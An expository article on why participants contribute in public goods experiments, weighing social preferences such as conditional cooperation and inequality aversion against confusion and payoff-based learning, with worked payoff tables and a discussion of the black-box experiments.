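# Kindness or Confusion: The Dispute over Why People Contribute in Public Goods Experiments

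## The public goods game and the contributions to be explained

A public good, such as clean air or street lighting, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Since people enjoy it whether or not they paid, each has a reason to leave the paying to others. Economists study this problem in the laboratory with the public goods game. Each member of a small group receives some money and decides, privately and at the same time as the others, how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the money in the pot and divides it equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. The experimenter sets the size of the increase so that each player earns most by giving nothing, although the group earns most if everyone gives everything.

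Participants in hundreds of such experiments have contributed a good deal anyway, and researchers disagree about why. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, called the two main explanations kindness and confusion. Kindness is his word for any taste for cooperation that people bring from outside the laboratory, whether benevolence or social custom; many writers call this social preferences. Confusion means that participants do not understand how their choices affect their earnings.

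### The payoffs

In the linear version of the game, player *i* starts with an endowment *E*, contributes *c_i* of it, and earns

*E* − *c_i* + *m* × (*c_1* + *c_2* + … + *c_n*)

where *n* is the number of players in the group. The number *m* is the marginal per capita return: what each member, the giver included, receives from one unit put into the pot. "Linear" means that *m* is the same for the first unit and the last.

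When *m* lies between 1/*n* and 1, giving always lowers the giver's earnings and raises the group's total. Fehr and Gächter (1999) derive this in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. Putting one more unit in the pot changes the giver's own earnings by *m* − 1, which is negative when *m* is below 1. It changes the earnings of the whole group by *nm* − 1, which is positive when *m* is above 1/*n*.

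*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) uses a version with four players, 20 tokens each and an *m* of 0.4. If nobody gives anything, each player earns 20. If all four give everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the pot holds 60. The three contributors then earn 24 each, and the free rider earns 44, because he also keeps his 20 tokens. Each token given returns 0.4 to every player, or 1.6 in total, so the giver loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them.

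A player's earnings at various combinations of giving look like this:

| Own contribution | Others give 0 each | Others give 10 each | Others give 20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 32 | 44 |
| 10 | 14 | 26 | 38 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 32 |

Within each column the top figure is the largest, and contributing nothing always earns 12 tokens more than contributing everything. Contributing nothing is therefore what game theorists call a dominant strategy, the choice that earns a player the most whatever the others do. A player who only wants money has no need to guess how much the others will give, which is a large part of the game's appeal to experimenters. In many strategic situations an odd-looking choice might rest on an odd guess about other people, but here, at least when the game lasts a single round, no such guess makes giving profitable.

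The table is also easy to misread. A participant who compares only the figure for everyone giving (32) with the figure for nobody giving (20) will conclude that contributing is profitable, which would be true if one player could choose for all four.

### What participants do

The usual experiment runs for about ten rounds. In the mid-1990s, Andreoni summarised the evidence as showing that contributions begin at about half of the endowment and fall to between 15 and 25 percent by the tenth round. His own standard game had groups of five, with 60 tokens per player and an *m* of 0.5. Average contributions fell from 56.0 percent in the first round to 26.5 percent in the last.

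In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West found a similar pattern in a much larger collection of 237 linear games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. Contributions averaged 49 percent in the first round and then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. At that rate, they would average about 27 percent in round ten, somewhat above the older range, so the usual decline may be a little gentler than the early summaries suggested. The games varied a lot, with group sizes from 2 to 100 people.

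Individual contributions vary widely around these averages. In Andreoni's standard game, 20 percent of participants gave nothing in the first round and 45 percent gave nothing in the last. When Fehr and Gächter ran the ordinary game, between 53 and 75 percent gave nothing in the final round, and the rest gave little.

Contributions also rise with *m*. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, varied the marginal return and the group size separately. According to Andreoni's lecture slides, *Experiments on Linear Public Goods Games*, they used groups of four or ten and an *m* of 0.3 or 0.75. People gave more at the higher return, and giving fell most steeply over the rounds at the lower one. Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies with 711 groups and also found a positive effect of *m*. She found that participants with experience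 of the game gave less, as one would expect if some early giving is a mistake. But Andreoni points out that people in their second public goods experiment still contribute significant amounts.

On the standard theory, *m* should make no difference to contributions, because giving nothing is the dominant strategy at both 0.3 and 0.75. But a token given at 0.3 costs the giver 0.7 and brings each other member 0.3, while at 0.75 it costs 0.25 and brings each of them 0.75. Someone who cares about the others should therefore give more at the higher return, since each token helps them more and costs the giver less. The higher return also reduces the loss from misreading the payoffs, so a confused person has less reason to notice the mistake. The effect of *m* is evidence against the idea that people ignore the payoffs altogether, but both kindness and confusion can explain it.

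### Fixed and re-formed groups

When the game is repeated, players may also give in order to encourage others to give more later, a motive that a single round lacks. Suppose the same four people stay together for all ten rounds, and one of them cares only about money. He gives his 20 tokens in round one, at a net cost of 12. If the fuller pot encourages the other three to give 10 more tokens each in round two, he gets 0.4 × 30 = 12 back, and he profits from anything more they give. He stops giving near the end, when too few rounds remain to recover the cost.

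This plan fails if all the players are selfish and all of them know it. Nobody will give in the tenth and last round whatever happened before, so giving in the ninth can't encourage others to give later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But a selfish player who only suspects that some of the others are not selfish can still find it worthwhile to give early. Contributions in a fixed group are therefore hard to interpret, because they could come from selfish or unselfish players.

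Experimenters deal with this by re-forming the groups at random before every round. Researchers call players in fixed groups "partners" and players in re-formed groups "strangers". A stranger who gives 20 tokens in round one may encourage three people, but in round two those three are mostly in other groups, where their contributions benefit somebody else. In Fischbacher and Gächter's sessions, a player still had a 72 percent chance of meeting any particular person again in the nine remaining rounds, but play was anonymous, so nobody could recognise or reward an old group member. In one set of sessions, Fehr and Gächter arranged the groups so that no two people met twice.

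The evidence conflicts on whether strangers give less than partners. In an early comparison that Andreoni describes in his slides, 20 strangers gave significantly more than 15 partners, the opposite of what the investment explanation predicts. Zelmer's pooled data, a far larger body of evidence, show higher contributions in fixed groups, so partners may do some investing. It matters more to the dispute that strangers contribute at all. In Andreoni's 1995 game, contributions began at 56 percent even though participants were in new groups every round. Reputation cannot explain those contributions, which leaves kindness and confusion as possible explanations.

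### The strategy method

An ordinary contribution reflects both what a person wants to do and what that person expects from the others. Someone who gives 5 tokens may be rather ungenerous, or may be willing to match the group but expect little from it. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, designed a variant of the strategy method to separate the two.

Each participant makes two decisions in the four-player, 20-token game. One is an ordinary contribution, which the researchers call unconditional. The other is a table with 21 rows, one for every average amount that the other three might give, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each row the participant writes what he or she would contribute in that case. Four invented participants, with only five of the rows, might answer as follows:

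| Average given by the others | Anna | Ben | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 13 | 8 |

Anna is a free rider. Ben matches the others' contributions exactly and Carla matches them in part; researchers call both conditional cooperators. David gives the same amount whatever the others give.

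The answers affect how much money participants earn. After everyone has finished, the roll of a four-sided die selects one member of each group, whose contribution is taken from their table, while the other three make their unconditional contributions. Fischbacher and colleagues give an example in which those three have put in 4, 6 and 8 tokens. Their average is 6, so the experimenter looks up the row for 6 in the fourth person's table, finds a 5 there, and adds 5 tokens to the pot, which then holds 23. Participants know when they fill in the table that any row could count.

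In effect, the person whose table counts moves last and already knows what the others did, so they don't have to guess. Because the game is played only once, they also can't hope to influence anyone. A player who understands the payoffs and wants only money should write 0 in all 21 rows. Ben's answer in the bottom row earns him 32 tokens, while a zero would have earned him 44. Many participants write rising tables like his or Carla's, and the two camps interpret those tables in opposite ways.

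### What people mean by confusion

Andreoni used "confusion" to mean either that the experimenter had failed to convey the incentives or that participants could not work out the dominant strategy. Others have used the word more loosely, and it now covers several conditions that would need different remedies.

A participant may know the rules and still not see that contributing nothing would earn him the most. He can work out that everyone earns 32 when all four contribute fully, and pass a test made up of such sums, without asking how one more token from him would change his earnings if the others' contributions stayed the same. Fischbacher and Gächter had every participant answer ten control questions correctly before play began, and wrote that they could "safely assume" the participants understood the game. Burton-Chellew and West quote the phrase as the assumption on which the rival view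 rests, and they dispute it.

Participants may also mistake the game for a different one. Many joint projects outside the laboratory succeed only if enough people join in, so people do best by giving when others give and holding back when they do not. A participant who thinks the experiment works this way will fill in a rising table much like Carla's while trying to earn as much as possible.

All the players choose before any of them learns what the rest have done, so no player's choice can influence the others in the same round. Some people may still believe that theirs does, as it could with a friend who was watching. A player who believes this may expect to gain by giving. Each token costs its giver 0.6, so he would break even if it led the other three to give 1.5 more tokens between them. A player who thinks that everybody will copy him expects 32 from giving everything and 20 from giving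 nothing.

Some contributions may also come from carelessness. Two of the 44 tables that Fischbacher and colleagues collected had no pattern that they could interpret, "except, perhaps, randomness". Someone who picks a number from 0 to 20 at random will give 10 on average, or half the endowment, which is where first-round contributions usually lie. This doesn't establish that players choose at random, since a group split evenly between full contributors and free riders would also average half. But the starting level alone is not evidence of generosity, particularly because errors can only raise contributions when the best choice is zero. *The stability of conditional cooperation* describes the learning view in similar terms: early contributions reflect a mixture of noise and confusion that fades as self-interested players learn how the game works.

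### What turns on the dispute

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, but the inference is good only if people understand the consequences of their options. Three participants might each put 10 tokens into the pot for different reasons. One knows that this costs her 6 tokens and does it because the other members of her group will receive 12 in total. Another thinks he will get back more than he put in. The third just clicked on the middle of the scale. The experimenter records the same contribution for all three, but only the first participant has shown that she was willing to give up tokens to benefit others.

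Much theory depends on interpreting that number correctly. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* opens with Fehr and Fischbacher's remark that sound knowledge of the motives behind altruistic acts comes mostly from laboratory experiments. Some researchers have argued that human cooperation needs its own evolutionary explanation if the contributions show a concern for fairness towards anonymous strangers. But these games give no reason to look for one if the contributions are mostly errors that people correct with experience.

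The two explanations also lead to different practical advice. Burton-Chellew and West argue that if citizens are fair-minded, a government could raise cooperation by stressing its altruistic side and encouraging people to expect cooperation from one another. If citizens are mainly self-interested and still learning, Burton-Chellew and West think the government would do better to offer incentives and explain when cooperating is in a person's own interest.

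## The case that contributions reflect concern for others

Economists on the kindness side, including Ernst Fehr, Simon Gächter and Urs Fischbacher, claim that people differ in their willingness to give. Some care only about money and give nothing when the game lasts a single round. A larger number will give up money for the group as long as others do too. In *Conditional Cooperation*, Gächter (2007) accepts that participants also make errors but argues that this conditional willingness to give is real, common and visible outside the laboratory.

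### Five motives and their predictions

"Concern for others" covers several motives, and they do not all predict the same contributions.

An altruist values what other people earn. Suppose she values a token held by someone else at a fraction *a* of a token she holds herself. In the four-player game with *m* = 0.4, contributing a token costs her 0.6 and gives the other three players 1.2 in total, so she contributes if 1.2*a* is more than 0.6, or *a* is above one half. This condition does not depend on what the others contribute, so in the 21-row table of the strategy method she would write 20 in every row if her *a* is high enough and 0 in every row if it is too low.

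A person moved by warm glow enjoys giving itself, apart from any good the gift does. She gives a token if the pleasure is worth more to her than the 0.6 tokens it costs. If the pleasure fades with each token, she may stop partway, like David with his flat 8. Changing the group size can distinguish her from an altruist. In a group of ten with the same *m*, a token brings the others a total of 3.6 instead of 1.2, which should make an altruist more willing to give. The token still costs the giver 0.6, so the warm-glow giver has no reason to change.

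Neither motive explains a contribution table that rises with what others give. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that in the linear game, both theories predict the same contribution whatever the others give. Gächter goes further and says that pure altruists should give less when they learn that others have contributed. That makes sense for a good whose later units matter less than the first, such as a second street lamp beside the first, but not for the linear game, where every token is worth the same.

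Contributions can rise with those of others if people dislike unequal earnings, want to return kindness (reciprocity), or follow a norm. Someone who dislikes inequality responds to the outcome, however it came about. A reciprocator responds to what people chose to do, and would treat a contribution of 10 tokens differently if a die had fixed the amount. A norm follower does what the group considers proper. If the norm is to match the others, the contributions she enters in her table will rise with theirs, but if it is to give half, she will enter 10 in every row.

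### When a dislike of inequality leads to giving

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, showed how a dislike of inequality could explain both free riding and cooperation. In their model, player *i* earns *x_i* and tries to maximise

*U_i* = *x_i* − *α* × *B_i* − *β* × *A_i*

*B_i* is the average amount by which player *i* is behind the others, counting zero for anyone who earns less than *i*. *A_i* is the average amount by which *i* is ahead, counting zero for anyone who earns more. Alpha therefore measures how much *i* dislikes being behind, and beta how much *i* dislikes being ahead. The model assumes that alpha is at least as large as beta and that beta is below 1.

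Everyone receives the same amount from the pot, so differences in earnings come only from what each player kept. Suppose that player *i* has given less than all the others and considers giving one more token. Her own earnings change by *m* − 1. Her lead over each of the others shrinks by one token, which is worth *β* to her. The total change is

*m* − 1 + *β*

and this is negative whenever *m* + *β* is below 1. No situation is more favourable to giving than this one. If she is level with some of the others or behind them, another token puts her further behind those players, which she dislikes as well. So a player whose *m* + *β* is below 1 gives nothing whatever the others do, even though she dislikes inequality. With *m* = 0.4, matching the others requires a beta of at least 0.6.

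That is a strong dislike of being ahead. If the others each give all 20 tokens, such a player must be willing to give up 12 tokens of her own earnings rather than end up 20 ahead of everyone else. The next table shows the case in which the others give 10 each, for one player whose alpha and beta are both 0.3 and another whose alpha and beta are both 0.7.

| Own contribution | Own earnings | Lead over each other player | *U* if beta is 0.3 | *U* if beta is 0.7 |
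|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 10 | 29 | 25 |
| 5 | 29 | 5 | 27.5 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 26 | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| 15 | 23 | −5 | 21.5 | 19.5 |

The first player does best by giving nothing and the second by giving exactly 10. Neither would give more than 10, because each further token costs her 0.6 and leaves her earning less than the others. Without any change in her preferences, the second player would give 20 if the others gave 20, and nothing if they gave nothing.

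The model also implies that one low contributor can limit what others give. Suppose the other three give 4, 6 and 8 tokens. The second player will give only 4, because another token would leave her earning less than the lowest contributor, and at this *m* narrowing her lead over the other two cannot make up for that. Likewise, a single free rider is enough to stop three people with a high beta from giving, if they know about him. Fehr and Schmidt use this to explain why selfish players can dominate the ordinary game although many people care about fairness. They argue that cooperation holds up when players can punish free riders, and Fehr and Gächter found that people do pay to punish them, even with no material benefit to themselves.

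The model probably understates how stable cooperation can be. Wolff (2017) inferred from people's choices that groups have stable outcomes with positive contributions far more often than Fehr and Schmidt's parameter values imply. It remains unclear why contributions so rarely settle at those levels.

### How many people give conditionally

The 44 people who filled in tables for Fischbacher and colleagues in 2001 were undergraduates at the University of Zurich, from fields other than economics. They played once, in 11 groups of four, and earned about 21 dollars on average. The researchers sorted them by the shape of their tables:

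| Type | Participants | Share | Average unconditional contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 22 | 50% | 8.4 tokens |
| Free riders (0 in every row) | 13 | 30% | 2.0 tokens |
| Hump-shaped (rising, then falling) | 6 | 14% | 9.0 tokens |
| Others | 3 | 7% | 12.7 tokens |

Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less, and just 11.9 percent of the entries in this group's tables were above the average they were responding to. Fischbacher and colleagues call this conditional cooperation "with a self-serving bias". Participants later filled in the table again in a questionnaire, without payment, and their answers were almost identical.

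The free riders' 2.0 tokens are a little hard to reconcile with selfishness, even if they gave in the unconditional decision to draw more from the person whose table counts. One token raises the average of the three by only a third, so someone who matches exactly would add a third of a token. That is worth 0.13 to the player who gave the first one, who would still lose most of the 0.6. At least some people who wrote a perfectly selfish table therefore seem to have contributed in a way that does not fit it.

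Later experiments reproduced the main pattern. Fischbacher and Gächter classified 55 percent of their 140 participants as conditional cooperators and 23 percent as free riders. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and tightened the definitions of these types, which earlier researchers had applied inconsistently. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern, with an average share of 62 percent according to *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022). Free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did, so altruism and warm glow, at least in their simple forms, can't be the main motives behind these tables.

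A recent survey from Hungary found an even higher share, though it is weaker evidence. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) reports 265 answers to an online questionnaire, of which 80.4 percent met the 2001 criteria for conditional cooperation. The respondents received no money, so a generous answer cost them nothing. The questionnaire also included two questions about the game, and people who got at least one wrong answered much like those who got both right. The researchers therefore kept everyone in the sample, but the similarity also means that people who misunderstand the game can produce the same rising table. The researchers also argue that someone who always gives less than the others should count as a conditional free rider, a label they applied to 13.6 percent of the respondents.

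### Whether the giving follows the payoffs

If people cooperate conditionally out of concern for others, they should do so more often when it costs them less or helps the other person more. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* with a two-person game in which the second player can respond to the first player's choice. The second player always earns more by refusing to cooperate. In the first study, 138 online workers and 152 students each played eight versions with different payoffs. The share who cooperated only if the first player did ranged from 27 to 48 percent across the versions, and more than 70 percent of participants changed their strategy at least once. Participants were more likely to return cooperation when refusing would gain them less and when it would hurt the first player more.

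These changes count against a fixed principle of returning cooperation no matter how much money it costs. They fit a concern for the other player's earnings, but also selfishness combined with random error, since people make mistakes more often when the mistakes cost them little. So Baader and colleagues had students play 64 versions of the game, enough to estimate each person's error rate separately from the weight they put on the other player's earnings. That weight was significantly positive for 66 percent of the second players. Another 12 percent always responded to cooperation with the choice that earned them the most.

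This is better evidence than a table of rising figures alone, because the estimates allow for mistakes. However, they treat mistakes as random, so they do not account for a participant who misreads the payoffs in the same way each time. Such a misreading is less likely in a game with two players and two options than in a public goods game with four players and 21 possible contributions, so the result does not show that people understand the public goods game as well as the simpler one.

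Gavassa Pérez (2022), in *Moral Rules and Social Preferences in Co-operation Problems*, tested which motive is at work. Participants played two versions of a two-person public goods game, one with an *m* of 0.6 and one with an *m* of 1.2, where giving everything also earns the giver the most. They also rated the morality of possible choices and played other games that measured their preferences. A dislike of inequality, a concern for whoever earns least and a wish to avoid blame best explained their contributions across the two versions. Many participants who gave conditionally at 0.6 gave unconditionally at 1.2, so they had evidently noticed some difference between the games. But preferences measured in one game don't always predict behaviour in another well. Baader and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Blanco and others in which people's measured dislike of inequality predicted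 average behaviour in a public goods game but was much less accurate for individuals.

### Donations and forests

Defenders of the preference view also point to behaviour outside the laboratory. Gächter describes an experiment by Frey and Meier at the University of Zurich, where students can donate to two student funds when they register each semester. The researchers told 1,000 students that 64 percent of others had donated in the past and another 1,000 that 46 percent had. Students who heard the higher figure were more likely to donate. In a similar experiment by Shang and Croson, callers to a public radio station pledged significantly more after hearing that another member had given 300 dollars. These donors were spending their own money on a familiar cause, so they can hardly have misunderstood a payoff formula. But they may have taken other people's gifts as a sign that the cause was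 worthwhile or a hint about the usual amount.

Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that each managed a forest in common. They used an experiment to measure the share of conditional cooperators in each group and a survey to measure the time people spent on patrols guarding the forest. They then compared both with the condition of the trees. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully. Conditional cooperators also spent more time on patrol, which suggests one way they kept others from taking too much.

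If rising tables were just noise, they should be unrelated to the condition of the trees, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that participants answer at random. It also fits less easily with other kinds of confusion, but does not rule them out. People in a well-run group may have learned that contributing to shared work benefits them personally when everyone else contributes, and then applied that lesson to an experiment where it is false. In that case, good management would have produced the rising tables. The study also compared existing groups, which may differ in other ways. In a later paper on Ethiopian forests, Rustagi concluded that success requires both formal rules and civic-minded people to enforce them. The effects appeared among young broadleaf trees, which cattle like to eat, but not among conifers, which cattle avoid, and this suggests that people were keeping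 the animals out.

### The assumption about understanding

Fischbacher and colleagues call a table of contributions that rise with those of others "an unambiguous measure" of a person's willingness to cooperate conditionally. Their design rules out reputation-building and guesses about the others as explanations, but not misunderstanding. Their only evidence against misunderstanding was that all 44 participants answered the control questions correctly, which they took to mean that the participants understood the payoffs and their implications.

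Gächter infers from the higher contributions in fixed groups that people see at once whether their situation rewards strategic giving. But a participant can notice that the group will stay together and still not realise that giving nothing earns the most in a single round.

The case depends on participants knowing that matching others' contributions costs them money. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* states this requirement and disputes that participants meet it, partly because most of them also planned to contribute more when computer co-players contributed more.

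## The case that contributions reflect misunderstood payoffs

If participants do not know that matching others costs them money, kindness cannot explain why they give about half of their endowment at first and much less later. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West, both zoologists at Oxford when they began this work, propose that many participants are "confused learners". In their analysis of 237 games, they describe players who start out mistaken or uncertain about the cost of contributing, then give less as they see how their contributions affect their own earnings.

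A player who wrongly thinks the pot is profitable may give a lot, while one who is unsure has a reason to give a middling amount. Suppose a player has 20 tokens and can't tell whether each token he puts in the pot will return 0.4 or 1.6 to him, because he has mixed up his own return with the group's. If he gives everything and the return is 0.4, he loses 12 tokens. If he gives nothing and the return is 1.6, he misses a gain of 12. Giving 10 limits the loss or the missed gain to 6. He contributes half of his endowment while thinking only of himself, and he will stop once he learns from his earnings that the return is 0.4.

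### The price of a contribution

Experimenters pay participants according to their decisions because they assume that people pay for outcomes they prefer, an inference economists call revealed preference. The inference fails if participants misunderstand what contributing costs them. When *m* is 0.4, each token contributed costs the giver 0.6 tokens, but participants have to work that out from the rules.

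Mistakes about payoffs do not cancel out in the standard game, because nobody can contribute less than zero. Suppose 100 participants care only about money. Sixty realize that they earn the most by contributing nothing, and the other forty pick a number from 0 to 20 at random. The average contribution would be about 4 tokens, a fifth of the endowment. An experimenter who expects selfish players to give nothing would count all of it as generosity.

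In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, Burton-Chellew and West (2022) object to using zero as the standard of comparison. People would give zero if they were both selfish and perfectly informed, so a positive contribution shows only that they are unselfish, imperfectly informed, or both. They argue that experimenters need a control group whose members have nobody else to benefit. They also wonder why experimenters routinely show participants their earnings after every round if everyone understands the game from the start.

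People who know the price of contributing and care about the others should give more when the price falls. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports a one-round test in which raising *m* from 0.4 to 0.8 cut the price of contributing a token from 0.6 to 0.2. Average contributions were 0.7 percentage points lower at the higher return, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −6 to +5. In another version with an *m* of 0.8, they were 4.7 points higher, which was also not statistically significant. These results fit poorly with the Fehr–Schmidt model, in which the beta needed to match others falls from 0.6 to 0.2. They are consistent with people following a norm of giving a fixed share.

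Contributions do rise with *m* in repeated games, and the confused learners hypothesis can explain the difference from single-round games. Players take longer to correct a mistake that loses them less money, but in a single round they have no time to correct anything. The single-round result is only weak evidence that people ignore the cost of contributing, though, because the intervals are wide enough to include a modest effect.

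### The experiment of 2013

Burton-Chellew and West published their main test in 2013. Its 236 participants, split across 16 sessions, had not taken part in public goods experiments before. They played in groups of four that changed at random before every round, and each received 40 new coins per round. Each participant made 80 decisions over four 20-round games and earned £12.40 on average. Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues later reanalysed the data and printed the instructions in *Learning in a black box* (2016).

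The experiment had three versions, which differed in what the players knew:

| Version | What players knew beforehand | What they saw after each round | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The rules and the return | The contributions in their group | 116 |
| Enhanced | The rules and the return | The contributions and everyone's earnings | 120 |
| Black box | Nothing about the rules or other players | Their own earnings | 236 |

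Each person played the black box and one of the other two versions, in an order that varied between sessions. They played each version once with an *m* of 0.4 and once with an *m* of 1.6. At 1.6, giving all 40 coins earns the most for both the player and the group.

Players could work out for themselves everything that the enhanced version added. Suppose the four members of a group give 20, 10, 10 and 0 coins when *m* is 0.4. Each receives 16 coins from the pot, so they earn 36, 46, 46 and 56. In the standard version they saw only the contributions, but anyone who understood the rules would know that whoever gave least had earned most. Burton-Chellew and West reasoned that generous players who understood this should give the same amount, or perhaps more, when shown the earnings, which made the benefit to others clearer. At the lower return, players gave less in the enhanced version than in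 the standard one.

In the black box version, the instructions did not reveal that participants affected one another's earnings. Participants were told they could keep their coins or put some into a "black box", which would use a mathematical function with a random component to determine how many coins they got back. They might get back more or less than they put in, but never a negative amount, and they might get something back even if they put in nothing. The function would stay the same for all 20 rounds.

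In reality the computer had connected four participants in an ordinary public goods game, and the apparently random part of the box's output came from the other three players' contributions. If a player put in 20 coins and the others put in 40 between them, the box returned 24 and she finished the round with 44. If she put in nothing in the next round and the others again put in 40, it returned 16 and she finished with 56. She could learn by comparing rounds like these that putting coins in was a bad idea, but the others' total seldom stayed the same from one round to the next. Burton-Chellew and West do not regard it as deception to leave players unaware of how their choices affected others, although they accept that some reviewers may have ethical concerns about it.

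At the lower return, contributions in the black box were much like those in the standard version. In both, they averaged between 40 and 50 percent at the start and fell to about 15 percent by the end. Most participants gave nothing in the last round, and about 4 percent still gave everything. (The 2022 paper calls round 16 the last, although the instructions promised 20.)

Black-box players could not have been giving out of kindness, since they did not know that anyone else stood to gain. In an essay on PsyPost, Burton-Chellew stresses that these players were definitely uncertain, because nobody had told them the rules, and self-interested, because they did not think they were in a group. Yet they played like people who had been told the rules and knew about each other. He and West infer that kindness is not needed to explain contributions in the standard game.

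### Whether equal contributions have the same cause

The black box removed both the other people and the payoff rules, as the following table shows. This makes the comparison harder to interpret.

| | Players know that other people benefit | Players know of nobody who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff rules known** | Standard game | Game with computer co-players |
| **Payoff rules hidden** | A black box known to pay other people too | Black box |

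Players in the standard game know the rules and know that contributing helps others, while players in the black box know neither. The effects of these two differences could cancel out. Suppose that knowing the rules would reduce average contributions from 45 percent to 20 percent if nobody else could gain, and that concern for others would then add 25 percentage points. Contributions would average 45 percent in both games, but more than half of the giving in the standard game would come from kindness.

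Such a coincidence would have to occur at both the start and the end of the game, which makes it less likely. The match at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because both averages are then close to zero and have little room to differ. The match at the start is stronger evidence, but it could still be a coincidence, since people who know nothing about the game tend to choose an amount near the middle, and people who think giving half is fair might do the same.

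At the higher return, behaviour in the black box no longer matches behaviour in the other versions. Nax and colleagues report that information clearly affected how much people gave, how quickly their contributions changed, or both, and that progress towards giving all 40 coins was slow, especially in the black box. Players in the other versions therefore seem to have learned something from the rules. If they also learned something at the lower return, they should have given less than players in the black box, unless kindness or another influence kept their contributions up. That influence could be the rules themselves, because a player who compares everyone giving with nobody giving will wrongly think that contributing pays. Players in the black box couldn't make that mistake because they never saw the rules.

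The drop in the enhanced version is harder to explain if people fully understood the game, since they would then have had nothing to learn from the display. But a list of earnings may also draw attention to who is ahead. Someone who dislikes being behind could already know that free riders earn more and still react more strongly when the screen shows it after every round. Whether the drop came from learning or from a stronger wish not to fall behind, it is not what one would expect from people who mainly want to benefit the group.

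Players in a session also affected each other's earnings, and therefore what each could learn, so the 236 participants did not provide 236 independent results. In 2022, Burton-Chellew and West dealt with this by grouping each participant with computer programs that contributed random amounts from 0 to 20 coins. In groups of three with an *m* of 0.4, participants contributed an average of 4.7 coins in the last of 16 rounds, compared with 3.0 in an earlier black-box experiment that grouped people with each other. The difference was not statistically significant.

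In the high-return game (*m* = 0.8) and in groups of twelve, participants still contributed about half of their coins after 16 rounds, whether they played with people or computer programs. When Burton-Chellew and West extended the game with programs to 40 rounds, final contributions fell to 6.2 coins in the high-return game and 5.4 in the large group. Asked for the best contribution in the high-return game, participants named 8.9 coins on average after 16 rounds and 3.5 after 40. Persistent giving alone is therefore poor evidence of kindness, because people who want only money can keep contributing for a long time if they have not discovered that it loses them money.

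### Replies from economists

Camerer (2013) replied within a few months in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*. He allowed that comparing preferences with mistakes might be useful for studying other species, but argued that evidence from a variety of experiments, cultures and brain studies supports the view that humans are prosocial rather than mistaken.

The breadth of that evidence gives some support to the kindness explanation, because a single misunderstanding is unlikely to produce the same result in very different tasks. Results from the public goods game itself add little, since people in any country can misread the payoffs. Simpler tasks, such as deciding how much money to give another person, leave less room for error. They can show that people are sometimes generous to strangers, which makes kindness a more plausible explanation of public goods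 contributions, but those contributions could still be mostly mistakes.

The economist Herbert Gintis gave a different reply to Live Science in December 2012, when the study first appeared online. He said that the study did not rule out social norms of generosity and showed only that knowing more about strangers' donations does not change a person's own behaviour. He added that people usually give more when they hear that the money will help flood victims in Bangladesh, and that nobody would contribute if the money bought extra cigarettes for a rapist and murderer in prison.

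Gintis's examples are good evidence that people care who benefits, but Burton-Chellew and West's claim concerns anonymous members of a laboratory group, who have done nothing to earn help and do not especially need it. He also understates their result, because giving did change when players saw what the others had earned. His point about norms is harder to dismiss, because a norm of giving something to a shared fund could explain contributions in the standard version. The similar amounts given in the black box do not rule out such a norm, for the same reason that they do not rule out kindness.

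### What biologists would have to explain

Biologists can explain sacrifices for relatives, who share genes, and for partners who will meet again and can return the favour. Anonymous people in groups that change every round are usually neither. If they knowingly pay to help each other, their behaviour seems to need a further evolutionary explanation, such as past competition in which more cooperative groups beat less cooperative ones.

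If the contributions are mistakes that people correct, evolution only had to produce people who can learn which choices earn them more. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* argues that humans evolved the flexibility to learn the payoffs of cooperating and of not cooperating. It relies on the studies by Burton-Chellew and his colleagues, so it shows that others accept their conclusion but adds little independent support.

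The outcome of this dispute matters less than both sides sometimes suggest. Even truly kind contributions may come from a habit of generosity that people formed among neighbours who could repay them and then carried into an artificial game with strangers. Such a habit would not require a special evolutionary explanation.

### What Burton-Chellew and West concede

Burton-Chellew and West's conclusions vary in strength. In the summary of their analysis of 237 games, they suggest that people in general are not altruistically motivated to benefit others and instead learn to help themselves. In his PsyPost essay, Burton-Chellew says more cautiously that people are not much motivated by their effects on others, "at least in these cooperation games". The experiments support the more cautious claim much better.

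In the 2022 paper, he and West accept that the similar contributions in 2013 "did not confirm" that players were learning from their payoffs. They claim only that one can't reject self-interest without assuming both that participants understood the game perfectly and that the similarity was a coincidence. They also call the black box a rather extreme model, since it treats all players as ignorant and interested only in their own earnings.

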